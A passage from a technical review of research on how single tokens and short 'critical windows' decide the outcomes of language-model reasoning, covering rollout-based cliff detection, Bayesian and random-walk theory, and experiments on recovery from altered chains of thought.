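| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 74.3% |
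| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 77.6% |

Between 9% and 48% of cliffs were deterministic, meaning the token had a probability above 99%. By the second rule above, these cliffs cannot be real, because such a token lowers the success probability by less than 0.01 and the test requires a drop of at least 0.18. The most likely explanation is noise in the rollouts. Ko and colleagues tested every token, and at a success probability of 0.5 the test flags a cliff where nothing has changed about once in 300 tokens, so a response of several hundred tokens can easily contain a false cliff.

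The deterministic cliffs also allow a rough estimate of how many other cliffs are false. If noise affects all tokens alike, near-certain tokens should make up the same share of false cliffs as of all tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, 66.8% of tokens are near-certain and 22.0% of cliffs are deterministic, so about a third of its cliffs would be false (0.220/0.668 ≈ 0.33). The same calculation gives about 70% for Qwen3-8B and 12% for Llama-3.2-1B. It assumes that near-certain tokens are equally common where noise is greatest, which may not hold exactly. However, the Qwen3-8B estimate is consistent with the small falls that model showed in fresh rollouts.

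This changes how to read two of Ko and colleagues' conclusions. They find that deterministic cliffs become more common as models grow, and infer that larger models fail less by chance and more through fixed tendencies. But if larger models have fewer real cliffs, false ones will make up more of the total. They also find that Qwen3-0.6B has the same token as its top choice at 44 of Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs, and suggest that the whole model family shares a bias, but two related models would agree just as often on any obvious next token.

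The evidence is much better for sampled-off cliffs, where the model sampled a token other than its top choice. Such tokens make up less than 5% of all tokens in every model, but between 18% and 62% of cliffs. For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues replaced each of 17 such tokens with the model's top choice, and the success probability rose in 15 cases.

### Training on cliff positions

If a few tokens cause many failures, training a model to avoid them should improve its accuracy. Ko and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. In their version, the rejected text is a single cliff token, and the preferred text is a single token at the same position that does not cause a fall. They collected the pairs from the GSM8K training problems and trained three models separately on each type of cliff.

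Training on uncertain or sampled-off cliffs worked best. Either type raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the GSM8K test from 61.5% to 66.8%, while deterministic cliffs raised it to 63.7%. Llama-3.2-1B improved from 39.3% to 45.6% with sampled-off cliffs and to 41.5% with deterministic ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, uncertain cliffs raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.6%, and deterministic cliffs made no difference.

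Training on the uncertain cliffs for Qwen3-0.6B used only about 18,000 tokens, while ordinary DPO on whole responses used 2.9 million and reached only 63.0%. But finding the cliffs required rollouts from every token of the responses to 7,473 problems.

The three types of cliff also supplied different amounts of training data. When Ko and colleagues reduced all three to the same size, deterministic cliffs still did worst for two models but did best on GSM8K for Llama-3.2-1B. Training on deterministic cliffs helped the two smaller models, even though these cliffs are probably false alarms and the training changed the probability of the cliff tokens by less than 0.1 percentage points. Some of the improvement must therefore have a cause other than avoiding decisive mistakes.

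### Finding decisive tokens without rollouts everywhere

Starting rollouts at fewer positions saves computation but does not work well for finding cliffs. Ko and colleagues found only 41% of the cliffs when they compared the success probability every four tokens. They attribute the missing cliffs to the probability recovering within a few tokens, but false cliffs would disappear in the same way.

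Entropy can be measured without rollouts, and it gives some information about where training has an effect. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) made reinforcement learning on reasoning problems more efficient by updating the model only at high-entropy tokens. Ko and colleagues found that cliff tokens had higher entropy than other tokens. False cliffs at near-certain tokens probably make this difference look smaller than it is.

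Under the second rule, a token the model was nearly certain to pick cannot have changed the success probability much, so researchers can skip it. In Ko and colleagues' data, that would exclude between 64% and 78% of all tokens without any rollouts. Uncertainty about a token makes a large change possible but does not guarantee one.

Entropy can be high at a token that doesn't affect the answer, such as where the model could use either of two synonyms. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied a task in which a model decides whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. Entropy was high where the model could continue with either "company" or "company's", although the choice made no difference to the answer. Pang and colleagues therefore used entropy only to shortlist positions. At each one, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model finish the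 response several times, and counted how often the answer differed from the original.

This check can make a harmless substitution look influential. If 30% of rollouts would have ended in a different answer even with the original token, then 30% will also do so after a harmless synonym is substituted. Forking Paths Analysis avoids this problem by comparing the rate for the substitute with the rate for the original token.

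### Disagreement between two models

Shen and colleagues looked for decisive tokens by comparing two models. They generated responses with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, and calculated at each position how strongly its predictions disagreed with those of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Their measure is the cross-entropy

−Σ_v p_b(v) ln p_r(v)

where p_b and p_r are the probabilities that the base model and the reasoning model give to token v. It is high when the base model favours tokens that the reasoning model considers unlikely.

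Disagreement was very uneven. The 1% of tokens with the highest scores were most common about 5% of the way into the response, and by 20% they were hardly more common than if they had been spread evenly. Words that organise the reasoning, such as "first", "so", "but" and "wait", made up 14% of these tokens, compared with 2% overall. These shares exclude tokens that Shen and colleagues could not classify with their word lists.

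They also found that the positions with high disagreement were largely those where the base model was uncertain, and took this as a sign that the measure identifies difficult decisions. But the overlap is partly built into the formula, because cross-entropy is the sum of the base model's entropy and the KL divergence between the two models. If both models give the same two tokens a probability of 50% each, they agree perfectly, but the cross-entropy is still 0.69 nats.

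Some of the early peak may also come from differences in style. Reasoning models tend to open with phrases such as "Okay, let's try to figure out", which a base model seldom uses, and this difference doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

To test whether the tokens matter, Shen and colleagues used the larger model to generate the next token wherever disagreement was unusually high, then switched back to the small model. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for this and other ways of choosing the positions.

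| Positions where Qwen3-8B chose the token | Share of tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% |
| Random | 25% | 26.4% |
| Start of the response only | 25% | 25.7% |
| Highest cross-entropy | 4% | 29.1% |
| Highest cross-entropy | 13% | 52.4% |
| Highest KL divergence | 8% | 55.4% |
| Highest entropy of the small model | 8% | 65.8% |
| All | 100% | 78.1% |

Replacing 4% of tokens, chosen by disagreement, worked slightly better than replacing 25% at random, so it matters which tokens are replaced. Replacing the whole opening of the response did no better than random replacement, so an early position was not enough by itself. With 13% of tokens replaced, the small model also did better than the reasoning-trained Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 43.4%.

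Shen and colleagues present entropy as a substitute for disagreement that takes less compute, since it does not require running the larger model at every position, but entropy alone also gave the best results. With 8% of tokens replaced, it reached a higher accuracy than cross-entropy did with 13%.

Much of the gain may come from the larger model's greater ability, although the paper's title describes it as restoring reasoning. Qwen3-8B has more than ten times as many parameters as the model it was helping, and every token it supplies reflects its own approach to the problem. A further test used two models of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it with reasoning training. Replacing 3% of tokens raised average accuracy only from 4.6% to 12.0%. Replacing 20% raised it to 55.4%, compared with 64.8% for the reasoning model alone. The gain was still disproportionate to the number of tokens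 replaced, but 20% of a response is more than "a few decision tokens".

The experiment also does not identify which replacements mattered. In a response of 1,000 tokens, 4% is 40 replacements. One of them may have corrected the answer while the other 39 changed only the wording, or many may each have helped a little. Telling these cases apart would require rollouts before and after each replaced token, but only at those 40 positions.

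## Why decisions concentrate in short stretches of text

Sampling from every position shows that the outcome distribution often stays steady for a long stretch and then changes within a few tokens. Li, Karan and Chen (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Blink of an eye*, which studies critical windows, short stretches of generation that determine some feature of the final output. In one of their examples, from an Anthropic demonstration, Claude stopped working on a coding task and began to look at pictures of Yellowstone.

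The term "critical window" comes from research on diffusion models, which create images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Features such as the type of object often emerge within a narrow range of noise levels. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved that such windows exist in diffusion models, but its proof relied on mathematics specific to them. The newer theory also covers language models. Cutting off the end of a text removes information, much as adding noise to an image does, and generating a new ending restores it.

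### Cutting a text back and generating again

The theory divides the possible responses to a prompt into groups, such as right and wrong answers. If someone removes the last c tokens of a response and lets the model write a new ending, the new response will almost always belong to the same group as the original when c is small. If c covers the whole response, the new one is a fresh sample and can belong to any group.

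Sampling one token at a time produces the same texts, with the same probabilities, as drawing a group of texts first and then a text from that group. A language model can therefore be analyzed as if it chose a group before it started writing, though it need not do so. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2025) explains why with the game of Twenty Questions. Normally, one player picks a word and answers questions about it truthfully. A lazy player could pick no word and answer each question at random, saying "yes" with a probability equal to the share of remaining words for which "yes" is correct. The other player could not tell the difference.

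The success probability at a position is therefore also the probability, given the text so far, that the response belongs to the "right" group. Bayes' rule describes how each token changes it:

odds after the token = odds before × P(token | right) / P(token | wrong)

The two probabilities on the right are the token's frequency among continuations that end correctly and its frequency among those that end incorrectly. In an earlier example, a token with a probability of 0.7 raised the share of answer A from 69% to 90%. That token begins 91% of the continuations that end in A but only 23% of those that end in B, so it multiplies the odds of A by about four, from 2.2 to 9. A token that is equally common in both groups leaves the odds unchanged.

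### The theorem and its proof

Let S be a group of texts, L a larger group that contains S, and R everything outside L. For example, S could be stories about cats, L stories about pets and R all other stories. S_c, L_c and R_c are the distributions of what remains of these texts without their last c tokens. S′ is the distribution of complete texts that the model produces when it continues from S_c. For a small number ε, suppose that

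TV(S_c, L_c) ≤ ε and TV(L_c, R_c) ≥ 1 − ε²

where TV is the total variation distance. Then

TV(S′, L) ≤ ε (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the total probability of R divided by that of L.

The first condition means that the remaining text hardly reveals whether the story is about a cat or some other pet, and the second means that it still shows the story is about a pet. When both conditions hold, the new stories will look like a random selection of pet stories.

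A critical window lies between two cuts. After the shorter cut, the remaining text still shows that the story is about a cat, so the new ending will be about a cat too. After the longer cut, the remaining text shows only that the story is about a pet. The text between the two cuts must contain whatever narrowed "pet" to "cat".

The proof has two steps. Let L′ be the distribution of texts that the model produces when it continues from L_c.

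- S′ and L′ result from applying the same process to S_c and L_c. A process that uses only the remaining text cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so TV(S′, L′) is at most ε.
- L′ can differ from L only because the model may continue a text from L in a way that belongs to R. Bayes' rule limits the average probability of this to max(1, W) × ε / √2, and adding the two limits gives the theorem.

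The limit is loose when L is rare. If L has 10% of the total probability, then W is 9, and ε = 0.1 gives a limit of 0.74, which rules out very little. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. L_c and R_c overlap by at most ε², so the probability of ending up in R is at most max(1, W) × ε². In the same example, this lowers the limit to 0.1 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.19.

The theorem assumes little about the model or the text. Any set of responses can be divided into groups, so assuming a mixture of groups rules nothing out. The model must continue from the remaining text alone, with the same sampling settings as before, as in ordinary generation. The one demanding requirement is that some cut satisfies both conditions. Li, Karan and Chen acknowledge that there may be none, in which case the theorem has no content.

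The theorem also doesn't guarantee a short window, because the window's length depends on how the groups differ. In the simplest case, two groups produce the same text up to some point and then become completely different within k tokens, so the window is k tokens long regardless of the text's length. Li, Karan and Chen model the Yellowstone example this way, treating coding and browsing as indistinguishable until the agent decides to search for pictures.

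### A random walk with two modes

A window can also be short when no single step is decisive. To show this, Li, Karan and Chen model solving a mathematics problem as a random walk on the integers. The walk gives the right answer if it reaches +A and a wrong one if it reaches −A. It is equally likely to be in a strong mode, where each step goes up with probability 0.5 + Δ, or a weak mode, where that probability is 0.5 − Δ.

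If Δ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. An upward step is 1.5 times as likely in the strong mode as in the weak one, so it multiplies the odds of the strong mode by 1.5. A downward step divides them by 1.5. If k is the number of upward steps minus the number of downward steps, the odds are 1.5^k. In the strong mode, k grows by 0.2 per step on average, so after 50 steps it is typically about 10, which gives odds of about 58 to 1. But about one strong walk in ten has still gone up no more often than down by then, so its odds don't yet favour the strong mode.

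For other values of Δ, an upward step adds about 4Δ to the logarithm of the odds, and k grows by 2Δ per step. The log odds therefore rise by about 8Δ² per step, and the number of steps needed to reach odds of 50 to 1 is

n ≈ ln(50) / (8Δ²)

This gives 49 steps for Δ = 0.1 and 196 for Δ = 0.05, so halving the difference between modes quadruples the number of steps needed to tell them apart. The number doesn't depend on the total length of the walk, so a window of 49 steps takes up about 5% of a walk of 1,000 steps and about 0.5% of one of 10,000.

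The window can also close long before the answer appears. If A is 100, a strong walk takes about 500 steps to reach it, but its mode is usually clear much earlier. Similarly, rollouts can predict a model's answer before the model has worked it out.

The paper's proof that the window's width is proportional to 1/Δ² covers only modes whose probabilities differ by less than 0.01. Under the proof's assumptions, the window is at least 180,000 steps long, which is longer than almost any response. The example therefore supports the general rule but doesn't predict how long windows in real text should be.

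### Windows inside windows

A text can pass through several windows, each narrowing a group of possible texts to a smaller one. Li, Karan and Chen describe this as a tree whose root is all possible texts and whose branches are increasingly specific groups. The more of a text someone cuts off, the closer the new versions are to the root.

In one test of whether decisions concentrate in short stretches of text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct filled in five blanks, each with a choice of two words. The first sentence was about a pirate or a ninja, the second about a dog or a cat. The experiment used 10,000 generations to estimate how often the model repeated all five of its original choices when it continued from the original text cut off at different points. The probability jumped exactly where the first letters of each choice appeared. If the choices were independent and evenly split, the probability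 would double at each blank, from 1/32 at the start to 1 after the last.

The result agrees with the theory but could hardly have been different, because the written word is itself the outcome. Once the model has written the "P" of "Pirate", it can no longer answer "Ninja". The test would have been harder to pass if the text had only suggested the outcome.

In a language model, the windows follow the order in which the text is written, so the choice between dog and cat comes second only because its sentence comes second. The number of nested windows can also grow in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the diffusion examples in the paper have far fewer levels. Li, Karan and Chen speculate that this could allow language models to learn more complex hierarchies.

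### Windows in reasoning

For a more realistic test, Li, Karan and Chen used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, six multiple-choice and one, called MATH, made up of mathematics problems. They took 400 questions from each benchmark, cut every response at several fractions of its length, and sampled 100 new endings per cut. They counted a critical window wherever the share of endings that gave the original answer, right or wrong, rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. With 100 endings per cut, sampling noise would almost never produce a rise this large. On MATH, 42.2% of responses by Llama-3.1-8B contained a window, compared with 16.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.2% for Phi-3.

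One window contains an obvious mistake. The problem was to count the quadrilaterals that have their corners at any four of six points: the five vertices of a regular pentagon and its centre. In the window, Qwen wrote that the centre had to be one of the four points, which led to an answer of 10 instead of 15.

Responses with a window were less accurate than responses without one on every benchmark. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

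| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73 | 28 | 40 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 53 | 50 | 38 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44 | 42 | 55 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| MATH | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 15 | 21 | 23 |

Much of this difference probably follows from the definition of a window. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time. A correct response starts with a 90% chance of repeating its answer, so this chance cannot rise by 50 points unless it falls first. An incorrect response starts with a chance of at most 10%, which must rise to almost 100% by the end. Windows will therefore be more common in wrong answers to easy questions, even if they do not cause the errors.

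*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) makes practical use of a similar asymmetry. It cuts each response partway through and generates a new ending. Correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones, so the method treats an answer as more reliable if it reappears.

The experiment did not test whether a window's width is independent of the text's length. The cuts were a fixed fraction of the response apart, so they were farther apart in longer responses. Temperature had no consistent effect between 0.1 and 1.0, where each model showed a different pattern. Windows cannot exist at temperature zero, where only one response is possible, or at infinite temperature, where every token is random.

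### Shifting evidence or growing differences

In this theory, a perturbation matters because it changes the evidence about which group the text belongs to. Small differences do not have to grow to matter, whereas in a system with a positive Lyapunov exponent they do grow. The success probability has no systematic drift, so if a token raises it from 0.69 to 0.9, it stays at 0.9 on average as the text continues.

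The two accounts predict different results in several experiments:

| Experiment | If differences grow exponentially | If evidence shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Halve a tiny perturbation | The runs separate later, by a fixed number of tokens | The outcome changes only if the halving alters which tokens appear |
| Change an early token instead of a late one | The early change has more time to grow | The position matters only through what is still undecided |
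| Replace a word with a synonym | The runs separate as they would after any other change of that size | The outcome stays the same if both words are equally common in each group |
| Measure between forking points | The distance between runs keeps growing until it saturates | The outcome distribution stays flat |

Most measurements of generated text fit the evidence account better, including the sudden splits that Jaca and colleagues observed and the smooth outcome curves between forks in *Forking Fast*.

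The evidence account applies only once a token has changed. It does not explain how a rounding error changes the token, which depends on the logit margin. Exponential growth also occurs where the state is continuous, as in the feedback loops that Jones studied.

Using these observations as support has a more basic problem. Bayes' rule holds for any model that samples its responses, so every jump in the success probability counts as a shift in evidence about right and wrong answers, even if the jump came from tiny differences that grew exponentially inside the network. To test the account, researchers have to choose the groups in advance and predict how much evidence a given text provides.

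Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this with prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a particular personality, such as a narcissistic one, and measured how likely its next answer was to fit the same personality. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's hidden state to push it towards or away from that personality. Their model of the log odds is a simple sum:

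log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the model's initial inclination, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The values of a, b, γ and α are fitted to the data. A positive α means each further example adds less evidence than the one before.

The formula predicts sudden changes in behaviour even though the evidence builds up gradually. When the log odds rise from −4 to −2, the probability rises only from 2% to 12%, but an equal rise from −1 to 1 takes it from 27% to 73%. On held-out data, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities across five personalities. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to switch the behaviour, with a correlation of 0.97. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar formula to how a language model picks up hidden structure from its context.

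These are the best quantitative tests of the evidence account so far, but in them the researchers supplied the evidence as examples. In a chain of thought, the model writes its own evidence, and no one has a comparable formula for how much each sentence adds. The fit also describes average behaviour over many prompts, not the course of a single response.

In diffusion models, the two accounts describe the same event. Stančević and Ambrogioni consider a model that can produce either of two images. While the noise level is high, the process stays near a midpoint between them. Below a critical noise level, the midpoint becomes unstable, and trajectories that start close together separate exponentially towards one image or the other. Random noise determines which one each reaches. For a perfectly trained model, the rate at which uncertainty about the final image falls is proportional to how strongly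 the data make trajectories spread apart.

*Meltdown* (2026) uses this mechanism to explain how a tiny change in the input can have a large effect on a generator of 3D shapes. Text has no exact counterpart, because it is discrete.

### Metastable states

Long flat stretches could also occur because a model gets stuck. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk between statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements into dense clusters. Hard steps, such as finding the right theorem to apply, connect one cluster to another and occur with a small probability ε. The clusters are metastable, meaning the walk stays in each one for a long time but eventually leaves.

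Suppose a cluster has M statements and only a few of them lead out. The walk is at an exit about 1/M of the time and, when there, leaves with probability about ε, so it needs about M/ε steps to leave. Kim and colleagues prove that for a problem requiring about K hard steps, the walk takes about KM/ε steps on average, apart from logarithmic factors. If the answer depends on which cluster comes next, the outcome distribution would stay constant within a cluster and change when the walk leaves it.

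This model accounts for both the long stretches and the sudden changes, but it is deliberately simplified. In it, each statement depends only on the one before, whereas a language model's next statement can depend on everything it has written so far. Kim and colleagues also prove results about the walk but do not measure whether real reasoning has such clusters.

Other research on metastable states concerns different processes. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), the internal representations of tokens form long-lasting clusters that then abruptly merge, but this happens from layer to layer, not over the course of a generated text. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studies models that repeatedly replace words in an existing sentence. At moderate to low temperatures, the sentence could stay stuck for thousands of steps. In ordinary generation,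 early choices persist simply because the model never goes back to replace a word.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) shows that early choices eventually stop mattering in a mathematical model of a transformer that reads its own output, if the temperature is high enough. The model then always reaches the same long-run state, wherever the text began. But no single temperature is high enough for every transformer.

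### Later tests and criticism

If a window has closed, changes to the text after it should have little effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a point in reasoning models' chains of thought after which the remaining steps barely affect the answer, even though the model often expresses doubt or checks its work in those steps. In one test, the researchers changed the numbers in the sentences after this point and made the model answer immediately.

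This test may exaggerate how settled the answer was, because the unchanged text before the boundary can already contain the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning tends to take the answer stated in the text instead of working through the steps again.

The same paper also reports that average accuracy rose gradually when the researchers stopped the model after each step and asked for its answer, from 0.14 after the second step to 0.27 after the third and 0.56 after the whole chain. This doesn't rule out sudden decisions, because each response could have one sudden jump at a different step, and because forced answers tend to lag behind rollouts.

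Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes a more serious criticism of studies that cut and resample a chain of thought. Rollouts usually have a token limit. If a solution takes 3,000 tokens and each rollout can add only 1,024, every rollout from the first few hundred tokens will fail. Rollouts that start later in the solution will begin to succeed only because less work is left, which can look like a sudden insight.

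To separate the two explanations, Bulut compared rollouts from partway through a response with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. The study used two small models and 89 MATH problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. Continuing the partial response clearly worked better than starting fresh in only one of the 178 model-problem pairs. On some problems that had an apparent breakthrough midway through the response, the model could succeed from just the first 16 tokens once the token limit rose from 1,024 to 4,096.

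Earlier reasoning still helped. In all nine cases where Bulut could match total tokens exactly, continuing the response beat starting again, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. But a fresh attempt with more tokens could usually reach the same success threshold, so the earlier text mostly saved computation and seldom made an otherwise unreachable answer possible. Li, Karan and Chen also limited responses to 2,048 tokens and did not compare their results with fresh attempts of equal length. Some of their windows could therefore have the same cause, although they tracked whether the original answer came back, not whether it was correct.

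Bulut also found that many starting points did not clearly favour success or failure. At 148 of them, the first four attempts had mixed results, so Bulut ran four more. At 55 of these points, between three and five of the eight attempts succeeded. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, but the four new attempts also had mixed results at 58% of the 148 points. The success probability can therefore stay at intermediate values, which is compatible with critical windows but not with the idea that every response switches once from failure to success.

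## Whether early errors persist or are corrected

The success probability can recover after a fall, as it did when Qwen3-4B corrected its arithmetic after two cliff tokens. Experimental results differ on how often this happens when the error comes early. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed a number near the start of a chain of thought, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5%. But in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that most models still reached the right answer after almost any disturbance. The two groups altered different kinds of text on different kinds of problem, which explains much of the difference in their results.

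### Wrong first steps

Liao and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 60 AIME problems with two reasoning models. They split each response into steps wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. A first step defined this way can be long. In a benchmark they built later, first steps averaged 1,355 tokens.

Liao and colleagues judged a first step by ending the reasoning there and making the model answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the first step led to a wrong answer. Some of the 40% reflects difficulty, because they pooled the problems into three broad groups by difficulty, and within each group the harder problems will produce more wrong first steps and more wrong final answers. The same comparison within a single problem would be as good as an experiment, because the model samples its first step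 at random.

The fall to 28.5% comes from a second test. Liao and colleagues took the summary that the model writes after a correct chain of thought, deleted the sentences that stated the final answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively". In the altered version, they also replaced the remaining mentions of the correct answer with a number that was off by 1 or 10. Accuracy was 94.8% with the intact summary and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The altered text is a condensed solution with a wrong result, so it contains much more than an ordinary first step.

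Errors that models make themselves do less damage. The benchmark, LaBoR, has 53 competition problems, each with a faulty first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. Liao and colleagues kept only first steps from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter relative reached the right answer, so the selection favours errors that persist. Even so, most of the eight models they tested lost only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points of accuracy (two to six problems) compared with starting from the question alone. The most accurate, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. However, the problems are hard, and a model that already fails on half of them has less accuracy to lose.

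Scoring the first steps of a response can also save computation. Liao and colleagues sampled the first 512 tokens of 64 responses, scored them with a reward model (a separate model trained to rate reasoning) and finished only the best 16. A majority vote among these 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used 28% to 29% of the tokens. A vote among 16 unselected responses would use 25% of the tokens and might do nearly as well. In another test with a 32-billion-parameter model, however, selection beat ordinary sampling when the openings were longer than 512 tokens. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to rate.

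### What the first token changes

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made the smallest possible change to the start of a reasoning chain by replacing its first token. They tested three models trained on responses by DeepSeek-R1. These models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Chains that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer than those that begin with "To" or "First", even when the researchers choose the first token.

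The first token could affect length simply by leading to different text. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues took existing chains, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the remaining reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 1,461 to 419 tokens when "To" replaced the first token of long chains, and rose from 48 to 510 when "Okay" replaced the first token of short chains.

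Most of the first token's effect occurs at a few later positions. When Liu and colleagues compared next-token predictions under two different first tokens, 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions reduced the gap in length by 51% to 96%. Like the perturbed prompts of Jaca and colleagues, the first token stays in the context, so it can influence a close decision hundreds of tokens later even if no difference has grown in between.

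The table shows the results when Liu and colleagues replaced the first of 50 tokens and kept the other 49. Accuracy on GSM8K changed by less than six points in either direction, but the effect could be large on the harder MATH-500 problems.

| Model | New first token | Remaining tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | "Okay", replacing a short opening | 354 → 2,806 | 66.5% → 77.6% |
| Qwen-7B | "Okay", replacing a short opening | 333 → 1,786 | 75.8% → 86.4% |
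| Llama-8B | "Okay", replacing a short opening | 337 → 2,272 | 58.6% → 78.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | "To", replacing a long opening | 3,503 → 1,368 | 78.0% → 73.5% |
| Qwen-7B | "To", replacing a long opening | 2,960 → 2,133 | 88.3% → 88.4% |
| Llama-8B | "To", replacing a long opening | 3,253 → 2,236 | 81.7% → 79.3% |

Accuracy seems to depend more on how much reasoning follows than on the token itself. The Llama model ended up with about 2,250 remaining tokens and an accuracy of 78% to 79% in both directions. An opening that contains no error can therefore still lower accuracy if less reasoning follows in which to find errors.

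### Openings that mislead

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole beginning of the model's reasoning with a prefill. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming questions. The prefill was uninformative rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a flawed solution with a wrong answer.

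Every type lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. When asked to judge whether a piece of reasoning was irrelevant, the larger models were almost always right, but they often continued the same text when it was placed at the start of their own reasoning. Yang and colleagues read 30 such failures by the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it kept following the irrelevant text in 28. It questioned itself at least once in 29 of the 30, but only about details of the wrong problem.

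They also tried adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the prefill. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the prefill was a flawed solution or a complete solution to an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Even then, accuracy with those two kinds of prefill reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

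### Near-complete recovery on solvable problems

The experiment by von Recum and colleagues left the model's own beginning in place. They used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic, all of which every model had solved. They cut each model's correct chain of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and altered it in one of seven ways:

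- Two alterations were meant to be harmless. A different model wrote one correct step, or paraphrased the whole chain so far.
- Two added noise, either random characters scattered through the last step or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical statement, or the opening of a chain of thought about another topic.

The original model then generated eight continuations of each altered chain, 2.9 million in total. Von Recum and colleagues counted a case as recovered if at least five of its eight continuations were correct.

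Most models recovered almost completely from most alterations. Recovery was weaker after early changes and weakest in the smallest model. On the logic problems, after one wrong step 30% of the way through the reasoning, 63% of the smallest model's continuations were correct, compared with 94% to 99.8% for the other eight models. Some of the smallest model's failures may be unrelated to the alteration, since a weak model can solve a problem once and fail on the next attempt. After five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 46%, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed at 99%.

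Recovery depended far more on the model that continued the chain than on the one that began it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued an altered chain from the smallest model. The smallest model recovered in only 67% of cases when it continued one from QwQ-32B, slightly above its 65% rate with its own chains.

The next table shows two effects by position. The first three columns of figures give the average change in reasoning length. The last two show how much recovery improved in the logic problems when the researchers added "Wait" after the alteration.

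| Position | Length after Wikipedia text | Length after a wrong step | Length after an unrelated opening | Gain from "Wait" after an unrelated opening | Average gain after the other six alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +236% | +41% | +90% | 20.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 30% | +218% | +54% | +102% | 10.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | +226% | +63% | +88% | 8.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 70% | +227% | +63% | +91% | 6.6 points | 1.0 points |
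| 90% | +239% | +68% | +108% | 6.7 points | 0.6 points |

In the logic problems, recovery from an unrelated opening at the 10% position was well short of complete. The recovery rate must have been below 80%, because it could still rise by 20.5 points. By the same reasoning, the rate at the 90% position was at most 93%.

Wikipedia text more than tripled the length of the reasoning on average, wherever it was inserted. The increase ranged from 53% to 665% across the nine models, with a median of 158%, and two models pull the average up. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a harmless correct step, so its increases are probably not due only to recovering from the inserted text.

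### Doubt and self-correction

Models often responded to a change with a sentence such as "Wait, hold on". Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify the 20 sentences after each change. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. This share rose sharply after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that ended correctly.

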